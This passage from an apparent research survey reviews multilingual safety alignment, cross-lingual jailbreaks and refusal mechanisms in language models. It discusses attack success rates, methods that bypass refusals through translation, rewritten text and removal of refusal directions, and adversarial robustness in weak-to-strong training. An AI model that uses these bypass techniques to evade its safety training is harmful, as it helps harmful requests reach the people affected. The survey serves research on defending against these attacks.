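Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, tried to close this gap by training a model to imitate a frozen copy of itself. The copy receives a harmful request in both the target language and English, with an instruction to reason in English and then reply in the target language. The model in training receives only the target-language request and learns to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. Training gives more weight to tokens where the copy is confident and the model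 in training gives the copy's choice a low probability. These tend to be the tokens that carry a refusal.

Training used XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail for the version that trains on replies written by the frozen copy. GPT-4o judged the answers, and incoherent or irrelevant ones counted as successful attacks.

| Language | In training | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after |
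|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 2.54% | 0.95% | 13.65% | 0.63% |
| Chinese | Yes | 10.79% | 0.63% | 6.35% | 0.95% |
| Arabic | Yes | 11.43% | 1.59% | 12.70% | 1.90% |
| Bengali | Yes | 13.97% | 0.63% | 22.22% | 4.76% |
| Italian | No | 22.54% | 2.86% | 13.97% | 1.59% |
| Vietnamese | No | 13.65% | 1.27% | 10.48% | 2.22% |
| Korean | No | 17.46% | 1.90% | 13.33% | 2.86% |
| Thai | No | 10.79% | 2.22% | 9.52% | 2.86% |
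| Swahili | No | 69.52% | 6.03% | 94.92% | 63.81% |
| Javanese | No | 39.37% | 11.11% | 19.68% | 17.46% |

Llama became much safer in all six languages missing from training. Its average attack success rate in those languages fell from 28.9% to 4.2%. Qwen improved about as much in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, but barely in Javanese, and its attack success rate in Swahili stayed very high.

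Most of that Swahili rate comes from invalid answers, which make up 57.14 of the 63.81 percentage points. Unsafe answers make up only 6.67. Qin and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the untrained model, so the drop from 94.92% could reflect fewer unsafe answers, fewer invalid ones, or both.

These results show that safety can transfer to new languages, but not that training in English alone is enough. The training used four languages, and both models already had safety training that the method could draw on.

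### Training on English alone

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran a stricter test in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled. Using DPO, they trained one version of each model on 2,889 English answer pairs and another on 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages. In every pair, the preferred answer was a refusal and the other complied with the request. They tested the models on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The table gives attack success rates for some of the languages and the average for all 12.

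| Test language | 8B, before | 8B, English only | 8B, 12 languages | 70B, before | 70B, English only | 70B, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.71% | 0.94% | 1.21% | 81.14% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| German | 26.18% | 1.67% | 0.71% | 49.80% | 1.40% | 0.07% |
| Polish | 78.96% | 2.04% | 5.80% | 88.93% | 2.12% | 0.55% |
| Slovak | 62.14% | 3.63% | 9.23% | 72.14% | 13.54% | 0.71% |
| Slovenian | 58.21% | 2.09% | 1.82% | 73.29% | 19.80% | 1.47% |
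| Latvian | 53.89% | 6.16% | 8.89% | 57.29% | 7.50% | 1.13% |
| **All 12** | 59.38% | 2.52% | 3.52% | 67.93% | 5.12% | 0.47% |

English-only training produced most of the improvement in every language. After this training, the 70B model was almost perfectly safe in English but complied with one in five harmful requests in Slovenian, a gap that an English test would have missed.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't sufficient, which fits the 70B results. They also write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their own figures the 8B model did slightly better with English alone. Among 8B models trained on one language each, English gave the lowest rates across languages, and Latvian and Lithuanian the highest.

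In the 70B comparison, the 12-language version had 12 times as much data, so some of its advantage may come from quantity rather than language coverage. A version trained on 34,668 English pairs would separate the two effects. The models also had safety training before their refusals were disabled, so English labels may have restored behaviour they had already learned in several languages. Safety might transfer less in a model without that earlier training.

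Some of the published rates, such as 0.05% and 1.47%, can't come from exactly 1,400 answers, because one answer in 1,400 is about 0.07%. The researchers may have excluded some answers or used different test sets. This discrepancy matters for differences of a percentage point or two, but it couldn't explain the gap in Slovenian.

### English is not always the safest language

Many models don't share the 70B model's familiar pattern of being safest in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on HarmBench requests in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful words in each English request with placeholders, translated the rest, and then filled in the placeholders in the new language. Attack success against Olmo 3.1 32B rose from 0% on the original English requests to an average of 13.7% on the translated ones. Against Llama 3.3 70B, it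 fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. The translated requests often contain details that the English ones lack, so language may not explain the whole difference.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found the same reversal on MultiJail. Of 61 model configurations (each one model at one setting for output randomness), 22 were least safe in English. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok, so the reversal is common in some model families but not general. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Answers showing that the model had failed to understand the prompt were too rare to explain this.

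A good English score therefore doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere, and a poor one doesn't mean that other languages are worse.

### PGR for each language

None of these experiments used labels from a weak supervisor. To extend them to weak-to-strong generalization, researchers would train the usual supervisor, student and ceiling model on English examples only. They would then translate a set of test prompts, measure each model's safe-response rate in every language, and calculate a separate PGR for each language *L*:

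PGR in *L* = (student in *L* − supervisor in *L*) / (ceiling model in *L* − supervisor in *L*)

The supervisor's score has to be measured in the same language as the other two scores, because using its English score would mix the effect of weak labels with the effect of changing language.

This PGR measures how close weak English labels bring the student to the safety that correct English labels would have produced in another language, such as Swahili. To compare the student's safety in Swahili with how safe it could be, researchers need a target-language ceiling model, trained on correct labels for Swahili translations of the same examples.

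The two can give opposite impressions, as in this made-up example of safe-response rates:

| | Tested in English | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 80% | 50% |
| Strong student | 89% | 59% |
| English-only ceiling model | 95% | 60% |
| Target-language ceiling model | 95% | 90% |
| **PGR with English-only ceiling** | 60% | 90% |
| **PGR with target-language ceiling** | 60% | 22.5% |

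The student seems to do better in Swahili than in English when measured against the English-only ceiling, but much worse when measured against the target-language ceiling. Both calculations are correct. The student is 31 points less safe in Swahili than a model trained on Swahili labels. Thirty of those points come from training in English and one comes from weak labels, so better English labels would hardly help this student, but Swahili labels might help a great deal.

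Krasnodębska and colleagues found that the 70B model's safe-response rate in Slovenian was 80.2% after English-only training and 98.5% after training on all 12 languages. A student's PGR would therefore depend heavily on which rate was used as the ceiling. For the 8B model, the rates were 97.9% and 98.2%, so the choice would make little difference.

It is unclear how much mistakes in English labels would hurt safety in other languages. One warning sign comes from a study covered in the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). In that study, a student model learned refusals from a teacher model, and keeping the teacher's ambiguous refusals in the training data raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points.

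### Translation errors

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one, which makes a model look safer than it is. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) attributes low attack success in isiXhosa and isiZulu to this problem. Harmful responses rose by about 12 points in each language when the attacks were written by people rather than by a program that relied on machine translation. But they rose by 20 points in Afrikaans, where the automated attacks had already worked well, so the people may have just been better attackers. The automated attacks provide stronger evidence, since they succeeded more often where the translations were better.

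Translation seems to matter less on MultiJail. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) compared the test's human translations with machine translations and found that attack success differed by less than five points. The difference was clearest in Bengali, the only low-resource language compared, where machine translation lowered the rate.

Zhang and colleagues looked for individual prompts that were harder to handle safely in one language than the model and the language in general would predict. They used an extended version of the item response model that Stewart and colleagues applied to HarmBench:

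P(safe) = σ(*a*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*b* + *γ* + *τ*)])

Here *θ* is the model's general safety, *δ* adjusts it for the language, *b* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the language's general difficulty, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. As before, *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but some of the most extreme values came from severe mistranslations, so checking the outliers may be more useful than relying on an average quality score.

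Mistranslation doesn't necessarily change a PGR. Suppose a share *m* of the prompts become harmless in translation and every model answers them safely. If a model's true safe-response rate is *s*, then

measured rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

This shrinks every difference between models by the same factor. If 20% of the Swahili prompts in the example had lost their harmful meaning, the supervisor, student and target-language ceiling model would score 60%, 67.2% and 92%. All three would look safer, but the PGR would still be 22.5%.

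### Judges that are weaker in some languages

Researchers often check a judge model in English and assume that it works in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that rely on English validation or report one reliability figure for several languages combined. XSafety also reports a combined figure. Its judge was right in 88.5% of 1,400 checked cases, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether it did worse in Bengali than in English.

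Zhang and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human evaluators less across ten languages than in English alone. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.80 to 0.83 across the ten languages and 0.96 in English. The judge may be less accurate in other languages, but the human evaluators may be too. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the evaluators used Google Translate for the rest.

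Qin and colleagues had people check their judge's verdicts and found over 97% agreement, but these people also read English translations, so they would have missed any harm that the translation removed. A second check compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 as judges on translated PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Self-distillation made Llama much safer by all three judges' ratings, but the attack success rate after training was 1.22% with GPT-4o and 3.00% with GLM-5.2. The overall improvement is therefore more reliable than small differences between methods.

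As in English, a judge's errors distort a PGR only when the error rate differs between the three models. Such differences may be hard to avoid in a low-resource language such as Swahili, because a small supervisor is likely to write worse Swahili than a large student, and the judge may misread broken sentences more often.

### Incoherent answers

A model that can't write Swahili can't give useful instructions for a crime in Swahili, but calling it safe would be misleading. Qin and colleagues count its unusable answers as failures, and Zhang and colleagues exclude them. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the judge flags the answer as unsafe. Under that rule, Qwen's Swahili rate after self-distillation would be 6.67% instead of 63.81%.

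The rule can even reverse the sign of a PGR. In this made-up example, the supervisor often produces nonsense:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and safe | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| Incoherent | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Unsafe | 20% | 30% | 10% |

If incoherent answers count as failures, the student's PGR is 40 divided by 65, or about 62%. If only unsafe answers count, the safe-response rates are 80%, 70% and 90%, and the PGR is −100%. The student writes much better Swahili than its supervisor but gives more harmful answers. Reporting all three rates would make this clear.

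Harmless requests can help reveal whether a model refuses everything or can't understand the language. Neuwinger and colleagues made harmless versions of their prompts by filling the same placeholders with innocent words. Attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded with only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench requests, but the model also refused 31.8% of the harmless versions. The true rate of mistaken refusals may be lower, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

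## Why safety behaviour transfers only partly between languages

A model that gives a harmful answer in Swahili may not have understood the request, or it may have understood but failed to connect it with the refusals it learned in English. Better English labels would improve safety in Swahili if the model handles both languages with the same internal parts, but not if it handles them separately. Researchers have investigated these possibilities by comparing models' internal states, switching off parts of models, and changing how a text looks without changing its meaning.

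### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for neurons that models use to refuse harmful requests in more than one language. A neuron here is a single row or column of weights in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. For each language, the researchers used 802 harmful requests with safe refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. They then took four steps:

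1. Switch off each neuron and measure how much the model's output changes, separately for harmful and ordinary requests.
2. In each layer, list the 3% of neurons with the largest average effect on harmful requests, and make a similar list for ordinary requests.
3. Keep the neurons that appear only on the harmful list. These are the language's safety neurons.
4. Find the ones that are also safety neurons in English. These are the language's shared safety neurons.

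The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose when the researchers switched off different groups of neurons. The last column covers only languages other than English, while the other columns average over all languages.

| Model | Test | Random neurons | All safety neurons | Shared safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Translated AdvBench | −0.2 | 25.9 | 9.5 |
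| Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 2.7 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translated AdvBench | 1.3 | 36.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 2.8 | 36.0 | 5.7 |

Refusals in other languages therefore depend partly on neurons that also matter in English. But switching off the shared neurons had only about a third as much effect in Qwen, and a sixth as much in Llama, as switching off all safety neurons. These figures don't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the core of refusal lies in the shared neurons.

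They also report that safer languages have more safety neurons, which is hard to reconcile with their data. On average, 94.7% of the neurons on the ordinary list for English were also on the harmful list, compared with 91.0% for Bengali. If each list holds 3% of neurons, safety neurons make up about 0.16% of all neurons in English and 0.27% in Bengali, although the models are much safer in English.

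### Pathways that connect the neurons

A follow-up, *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), looked at connections between safety neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The researchers linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones, or if changing the earlier neuron clearly changed the later one. The links that a language has in common with English form its shared pathway.

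Disabling a pathway meant replacing its neurons' activity with their average on ordinary requests. On translated AdvBench, disabling the shared pathways raised attack success in languages other than English from 32.5% to 91.7% for Qwen3 8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling random pathways of the same size had almost no effect.

A stricter control tested whether disabling any important neurons would have the same effect. In Qwen, the researchers disabled safety neurons that were similarly important and active but didn't belong to the pathways. Attack success on translated AdvBench rose by 9.3 points, compared with 61.1 points when they disabled the pathway neurons. This is stronger evidence for shared machinery than the neuron study provides, at least in Qwen.

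### Training on English alone

Disabling part of a model shows whether existing refusals depend on it, but not whether English training will improve refusals in other languages. Both studies tested for that improvement by training only the English safety neurons or pathways. One version of the training used English examples alone, which were the only high-resource data in either study, and the other added translations. The table gives attack success rates averaged over several languages, including English.

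| Study | Model | Test | Before | English only | With translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench | 7.77% | 42.88% | 0.33% |
| Neurons | Gemma 2 9B | MultiJail | 10.93% | 23.49% | 1.59% |
| Neurons | Qwen3 8B | AdvBench | 15.60% | 12.20% | 1.13% |
| Neurons | Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 19.86% | 21.72% | 8.75% |
| Neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 30.22% | 7.22% | 0.22% |
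| Neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 31.47% | 10.98% | 2.22% |
| Pathways | Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Pathways | Gemma 2 9B | MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Pathways | Qwen3 8B | AdvBench | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Pathways | Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

English-only training made Llama much safer, but it made Gemma far less safe in one study and safer in the other. The bad result for Gemma may be unreliable, because in another comparison Zhang and colleagues print the same two scores for Gemma as for Llama, which looks like a copying error.

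Qwen's apparent decline on MultiJail in the pathway study is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Miao and colleagues report its rate before training as 28.11%, with the same 8.29% for the version with translations. Compared with that 28.11%, English-only training helped slightly.

Adding translations worked better in every row, although this also provided more training data. The benefit extended to languages left out of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on every language except Bengali, the success rate of attacks in Bengali fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on the two tests. So safety can transfer to an unseen language, but more reliably from several languages than from English alone.

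Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why shared pathways aren't enough. Let *g*ₑ be the gradient that English examples produce on the shared weights, meaning the list of numbers that determines how training adjusts each weight. Let *gₒ* be the gradient from examples in another language. After a small training step, the safety loss in the other language changes by approximately

change in loss ≈ −η(*g*ₑ · *gₒ* + α *gₒ* · *gₒ*)

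Here η is the step size, α is the weight given to examples in the other language, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A lower loss means safer behaviour. With English-only training, α is zero, so the effect on the other language depends entirely on *g*ₑ · *gₒ*. The other language becomes safer if the two languages need similar changes, which makes this product positive, and less safe if they need opposite changes, even though both use the same weights.

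### Weak links to English in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found little sign of shared mechanisms in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They translated English questions that a model should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote a localised version of each question, with phrasing and references more natural in their community.

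The researchers then averaged a model's hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gives the English refusal direction, *r*ₑ. They calculated a similar vector, *rₗ*, for each African language and measured how much of the English direction it retains:

retained share = (*r*ₑ · *rₗ*) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ)

A share of 100% means harmful and harmless prompts in another language differ as much along the English direction as they do in English. Zero means they don't differ along it, and a negative share means they differ the opposite way. For example, if *r*ₑ is (4, 0) and *r*ₗ is (1, 3), the share is 4/16, or 25%. The model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt in that language, but mostly along another direction.

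The table gives the retained share for translated prompts, measured at layer 16 of each model.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Localised prompts gave results within about three points of these. The average probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal was also low, at 1.05% for translated prompts and 1.15% for localised ones.

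Oppong and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, because they didn't alter the hidden states to see whether refusals changed. They also warn that models split text in these languages, especially Amharic, into many small fragments, which may distort the hidden states before any safety processing begins. Garbled output could also lower the measured probability of refusal.

Another weakness is that the harmless English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, while the Twi ones came from a collection of translated sentences. The vectors may therefore reflect differences in topic and format as well as harm, which could make the languages look less alike than they are.

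Oppong and colleagues argue that models understand these requests without connecting them to refusal. Their main example is Mistral agreeing, in Swahili, to help find a buyer for stolen goods. But they note beside the full example in their appendix that the model had only a limited understanding of the request.

### Adding and removing the English refusal direction

Experiments that alter hidden states give a more favourable picture of shared machinery. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, removed the English refusal direction while models answered harmful requests in 14 languages. If *x* is a hidden state and *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the altered state is

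*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

This changes only the hidden state's component along *r*. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply across the languages. Removing directions taken from Chinese, German or Thai prompts also raised compliance, to near or above 90% in almost every language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, removing the English direction raised the rate to 87%.

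Wang and colleagues conclude that languages share a refusal mechanism but don't activate it equally well. In languages other than English, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts are often closer together, so a harmful request may not produce a strong enough signal to trigger a refusal.

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very weak safety. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. Adding the English direction to the hidden states reduced compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The English mechanism can therefore produce refusals in all three languages, though less reliably in Bashkir and Tajik. This doesn't show that the model can tell which requests to refuse, since adding the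 direction might also make it refuse harmless ones.

Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir direction didn't raise compliance even in Bashkir, where compliance fell from 88% to 72%. Bashkir prompts apparently produce a signal that is too weak or noisy to control refusal.

Ivanova also found that results can depend on which layer researchers measure. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were more alike around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction matched the English one best around layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues measured their low retained shares at layer 16, so they might have missed similarities at other layers.

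Transfer also depends on the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) broke hidden states down into simpler features in three models and eight languages. Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but those features predicted harmful or safe answers best in the late layers. In the late layers, safety features were closely related to features that identify the prompt's language in Llama and Qwen, but largely separate from them in Gemma. A model may thus recognise harm in much the same way across languages, while whether it refuses still depends on the language.

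### Understanding a request without refusing it

Models usually understand less and behave less safely in natural languages with little training data, which makes it hard to tell poor comprehension from poor transfer of safety. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by rewriting English text with simple, reversible rules that changed its appearance but kept its content. Models learned to work with the rewritten text through extra training or from examples in the prompt.

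The researchers then gave each model ordinary and rewritten versions of the same questions. They measured usefulness with tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, and they measured safety with harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows models that had extra training. Its usefulness score is the average of the three tests, calculated from the study's figures.

| Model | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, rewritten | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, rewritten |
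|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.2% | 77.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9% | 57.9% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmless training data only | 59.7% | 59.6% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% | 49.4% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 37.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.3% | 50.6% | 80.3% | 78.0% |

After extra training, GPT-4.1 mini was almost as useful with rewritten text as with ordinary text, but it gave harmful answers more than five times as often. Poor comprehension can't explain the increase, because the model gave no harmful answers before the training, when it couldn't understand rewritten text and scored zero on all three tests.

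There were two exceptions. Qwen's mathematics score fell from 75.0% to 4.7%, so it didn't learn to use the rewritten text equally well for every task. Mistral was already so unsafe with ordinary text that its safety could not fall much further.

The extra training in most rows included some harmful material, which could have weakened safety. But Llama gave harmful answers to 40.3% of rewritten requests even after training on harmless material alone. Harmful answers also rose when models learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini's scores on the usefulness tests changed by at most 7.3 points.

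When Li and colleagues added enough random errors to make the rewritten text unreadable, harmful answers mostly disappeared, and so did the models' usefulness. With one type of error, however, 45% of answers were still harmful even when the models got almost none of the test questions right. Ordinary tests may therefore miss some of what a model understands.

This experiment shows that a model can understand text in an unfamiliar form without applying its safety training to it. It doesn't show how often this happens in natural languages, because pretraining data includes plenty of Swahili but little or no text rewritten by these rules. Training on harmless material may also have taught Llama to help with any request in rewritten text. Li and colleagues leave open whether models convert the text back into ordinary English internally or learn a shallower association between questions and answers.

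### Predictions for a student trained on weak English labels

None of these studies used labels from a weak supervisor, so the predictions here are inferences.

If the student model refuses through mostly the same internal mechanisms in English and Swahili, weak English labels should make it safer in both. PGR should also be similar in both languages when the ceiling model is likewise trained only on English. The supervisor's systematic mistakes would carry over too. If it often labels polite requests for help with fraud as harmless, the student should comply with them in both languages.

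If the two languages use separate representations, training on English labels would barely affect the model's behaviour in Swahili, whether or not the labels were correct. PGR could then be misleading. Suppose the strong model gives safe answers to 55% of harmful Swahili requests before any safety training, and training on English labels doesn't change this. The student and the English-only ceiling model would both score 55%. If the supervisor scored 50%, PGR would be 100%, although the student had learned nothing about safety in Swahili. Testing the strong model before its safety training would show that it already scored 55%.

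If the languages share a refusal mechanism that Swahili prompts trigger only weakly, the student should refuse blatantly harmful Swahili requests but comply with subtler ones. Correcting the English labels might not help much, because the student would still have trouble telling harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones.

Finally, if comprehension transfers between languages more easily than safety does, a stronger student could be more dangerous than its supervisor. As in the earlier example with incoherent answers, the student's PGR could be negative if only harmful answers count as failures, and a larger student with better Swahili might score even lower. In that case, a few refusals written in Swahili might help more than many higher-quality English labels.

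### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test these predictions by planting a known error in the English labels for one type of harm, such as fraud. They would train one copy of a strong model on the weak supervisor's usual English labels, and another copy on the same labels with all fraud marked as harmless. They would then test both copies on requests for help with fraud in English and Swahili.

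Comparing two copies of one model shows how much the planted error lowers the refusal rate in each language. This drop is more informative than a single Swahili score because a bad translation or a weak judge should affect both copies in much the same way.

The strong model should start without safety training, as in a leave-one-out test. A model pretrained and then tuned only on harmless instruction data would be a cleaner starting point than a model with disabled refusals, such as the ones Krasnodębska and colleagues used.

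Two further tests would help explain the result. Asking the student harmless questions about fraud in Swahili, such as how to recognise a scam, would show whether it understands the topic in that language. Adding the English refusal direction would show whether the English mechanism can produce refusals in Swahili.

| Explanation | Understands Swahili questions about fraud | Planted error lowers Swahili refusals | English direction produces Swahili refusals |
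|---|---|---|---|
| Shared machinery | Yes | About as much as in English | Yes |
| Shared mechanism, weakly triggered | Yes | Less than in English | Yes |
| Separate representations | Yes | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Poor comprehension | No | Hardly at all | Possibly |

The experiment would work only if the copy with the usual labels refused a fair number of Swahili requests. If it refused almost none, the planted error could barely lower the refusal rate, and the results would look the same whether the languages shared machinery or had separate representations. Researchers should therefore include several languages, from those in which English-only training works well to those in which it barely works.

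## Robustness to fixed adversarial inputs

A fixed attack set contains inputs altered to make a model fail, unlike most of the unfamiliar test inputs discussed so far. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether students handle these altered inputs better than their supervisors do, and whether a more robust supervisor produces a more robust student. They asked the same questions about fairness, privacy and changes in writing style.

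### Models and test data

The models came from the Pythia family. In the main experiments, a 14-million-parameter (14M) model supervised a 410M student. Other experiments used a 70M supervisor or a 1B student, and one used a 6.9B student. For the robustness tests, each model had an added layer that outputs a label instead of text.

Both robustness test sets come from *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first consists of rewritten versions of 872 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Some versions contain misspellings or Shakespearean words such as "doth", and others are paraphrases in the style of tweets, the Bible or Romantic poetry. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained their models on other SST-2 sentences in their original style. The change in style is a deployment shift but not an attack, because nobody chose the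 rewrites to fool a model.

The second test set, AdvGLUE++, does contain attacks, and covers six tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Five attack programs altered individual words, for example by adding typos or substituting near-synonyms, to change a model's answer while preserving the meaning of the text. They optimised these changes against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

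Pawelczyk and colleagues used 40% of the AdvGLUE++ examples for training the supervisor, 40% for the supervisor to label, and 20% for testing. Models trained for robustness therefore saw the same kinds of attack in training and testing.

### Robust accuracy

The study measures robustness as the share of altered inputs that a model classifies correctly. If *x*′ᵢ is an altered input, *yᵢ* its correct label and *f* the model, then

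robust accuracy = (number of inputs for which *f*(*x*′ᵢ) = *yᵢ*) / (number of altered inputs)

Robust accuracy depends on general ability as well as robustness. Suppose a supervisor classifies 80 of 100 original sentences correctly and a student classifies 90 correctly. If an attack flips a tenth of each model's correct answers and leaves the wrong ones wrong, their robust accuracies are 72% and 81%. The student scores nine points higher, although the attack was equally effective against both.

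*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by counting only the inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary text separately but don't make this adjustment, so some of their students' advantage may not come from resisting attacks.

### Three training conditions

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared students trained under three conditions:

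1. Neither model receives robustness training, as in the original weak-to-strong design.
2. Only the supervisor receives robustness training.
3. Both models receive it, but the student still has only the supervisor's labels.

For AdvGLUE++, robustness training meant learning from original and altered text together:

total loss = (1 − λ) × loss on original text + λ × loss on altered text

The researchers chose a λ of 0.3 using the test examples, which may have inflated the scores slightly. Robustness peaked at a λ of about 0.4, while accuracy on original text fell steadily as λ rose.

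For style changes, the researchers instead added random noise to the numbers that represent each word, so that the model learned to ignore small differences. To get a ceiling model, they trained the strong model on correct labels with different amounts of robustness training, then kept the version that best balanced robustness and ordinary accuracy.

### Results

Pawelczyk and colleagues check whether the student does better than the supervisor but worse than the ceiling model, rather than calculating a PGR. The table shows where they found this ordering with the 14M supervisor and the 410M student. For fairness and privacy, "special training" means training for that property.

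| Special training | Style changes | AdvGLUE++ | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Students beat their supervisors on both kinds of robustness even without robustness training, which surprised the researchers. When only the supervisor received this training, its accuracy on AdvGLUE++ rose from 71% to 78%. The student also improved, but no longer surpassed its supervisor. On style-shifted text, the student still scored higher, with 75% against the supervisor's 72%.

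Training both models restored the pattern on AdvGLUE++. The pattern appeared for fairness only when both models were trained, with fairness measured as the difference in how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women. Special training for fairness or adversarial robustness lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.5%.

Reporting the supervisor-only result as a PGR would make it look worse than it is. Suppose the supervisor's robust accuracy rises from 71% to 78% and the student's rises from 75% to 77%, while the ceiling model scores 81% both times. PGR falls from 40% to −33%, even though the student has become more robust.

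### Why a robust supervisor wasn't enough

In the supervisor-only condition, the student never trained on altered text. A supervisor will label an ordinary bad review "negative" even if adding a typo would change its answer, so the student can learn little about handling typos from labels on ordinary text.

*Robust SuperAlignment* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for models that process both images and text. It argues that standard weak-to-strong training usually fails to pass on adversarial robustness because the training doesn't include adversarial examples. The paper proposes a method that gives more weight to some of the supervision and refines the guidance the student receives.

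The same problem could arise with safety labels. A supervisor might recognise a dangerous request inside a role-play, but if it labels only plainly worded requests, the student may not learn to recognise disguised ones. An obvious remedy would be to have the supervisor label disguised requests too, provided it labels them correctly.

### Other model sizes

With the 70M supervisor, neither the 410M nor the 1-billion-parameter student showed the expected improvement on AdvGLUE++, even when both supervisor and student received robustness training. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the student may be able to learn robustness independently, but that doesn't explain why it failed to surpass its supervisor. The 70M supervisor was generally more robust than the 14M one, so there may have been less room for improvement.

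A better supervisor also may not make its student more robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) found that in image classification, a more robust teacher often fails to improve its student's robustness or even reduces it, although the students also train on altered images. The paper attributes this to confident labels on examples the student can't learn, which lead the student to memorise noise. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation in weak-to-strong training.

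The 6.9B student followed the usual pattern when both models received special training, but its supervisor was the 14M model, so this result doesn't show whether larger students would also surpass the 70M supervisor. A 14M model is tiny even compared with GPT-2, which makes it easy to surpass.

### Why privacy got worse

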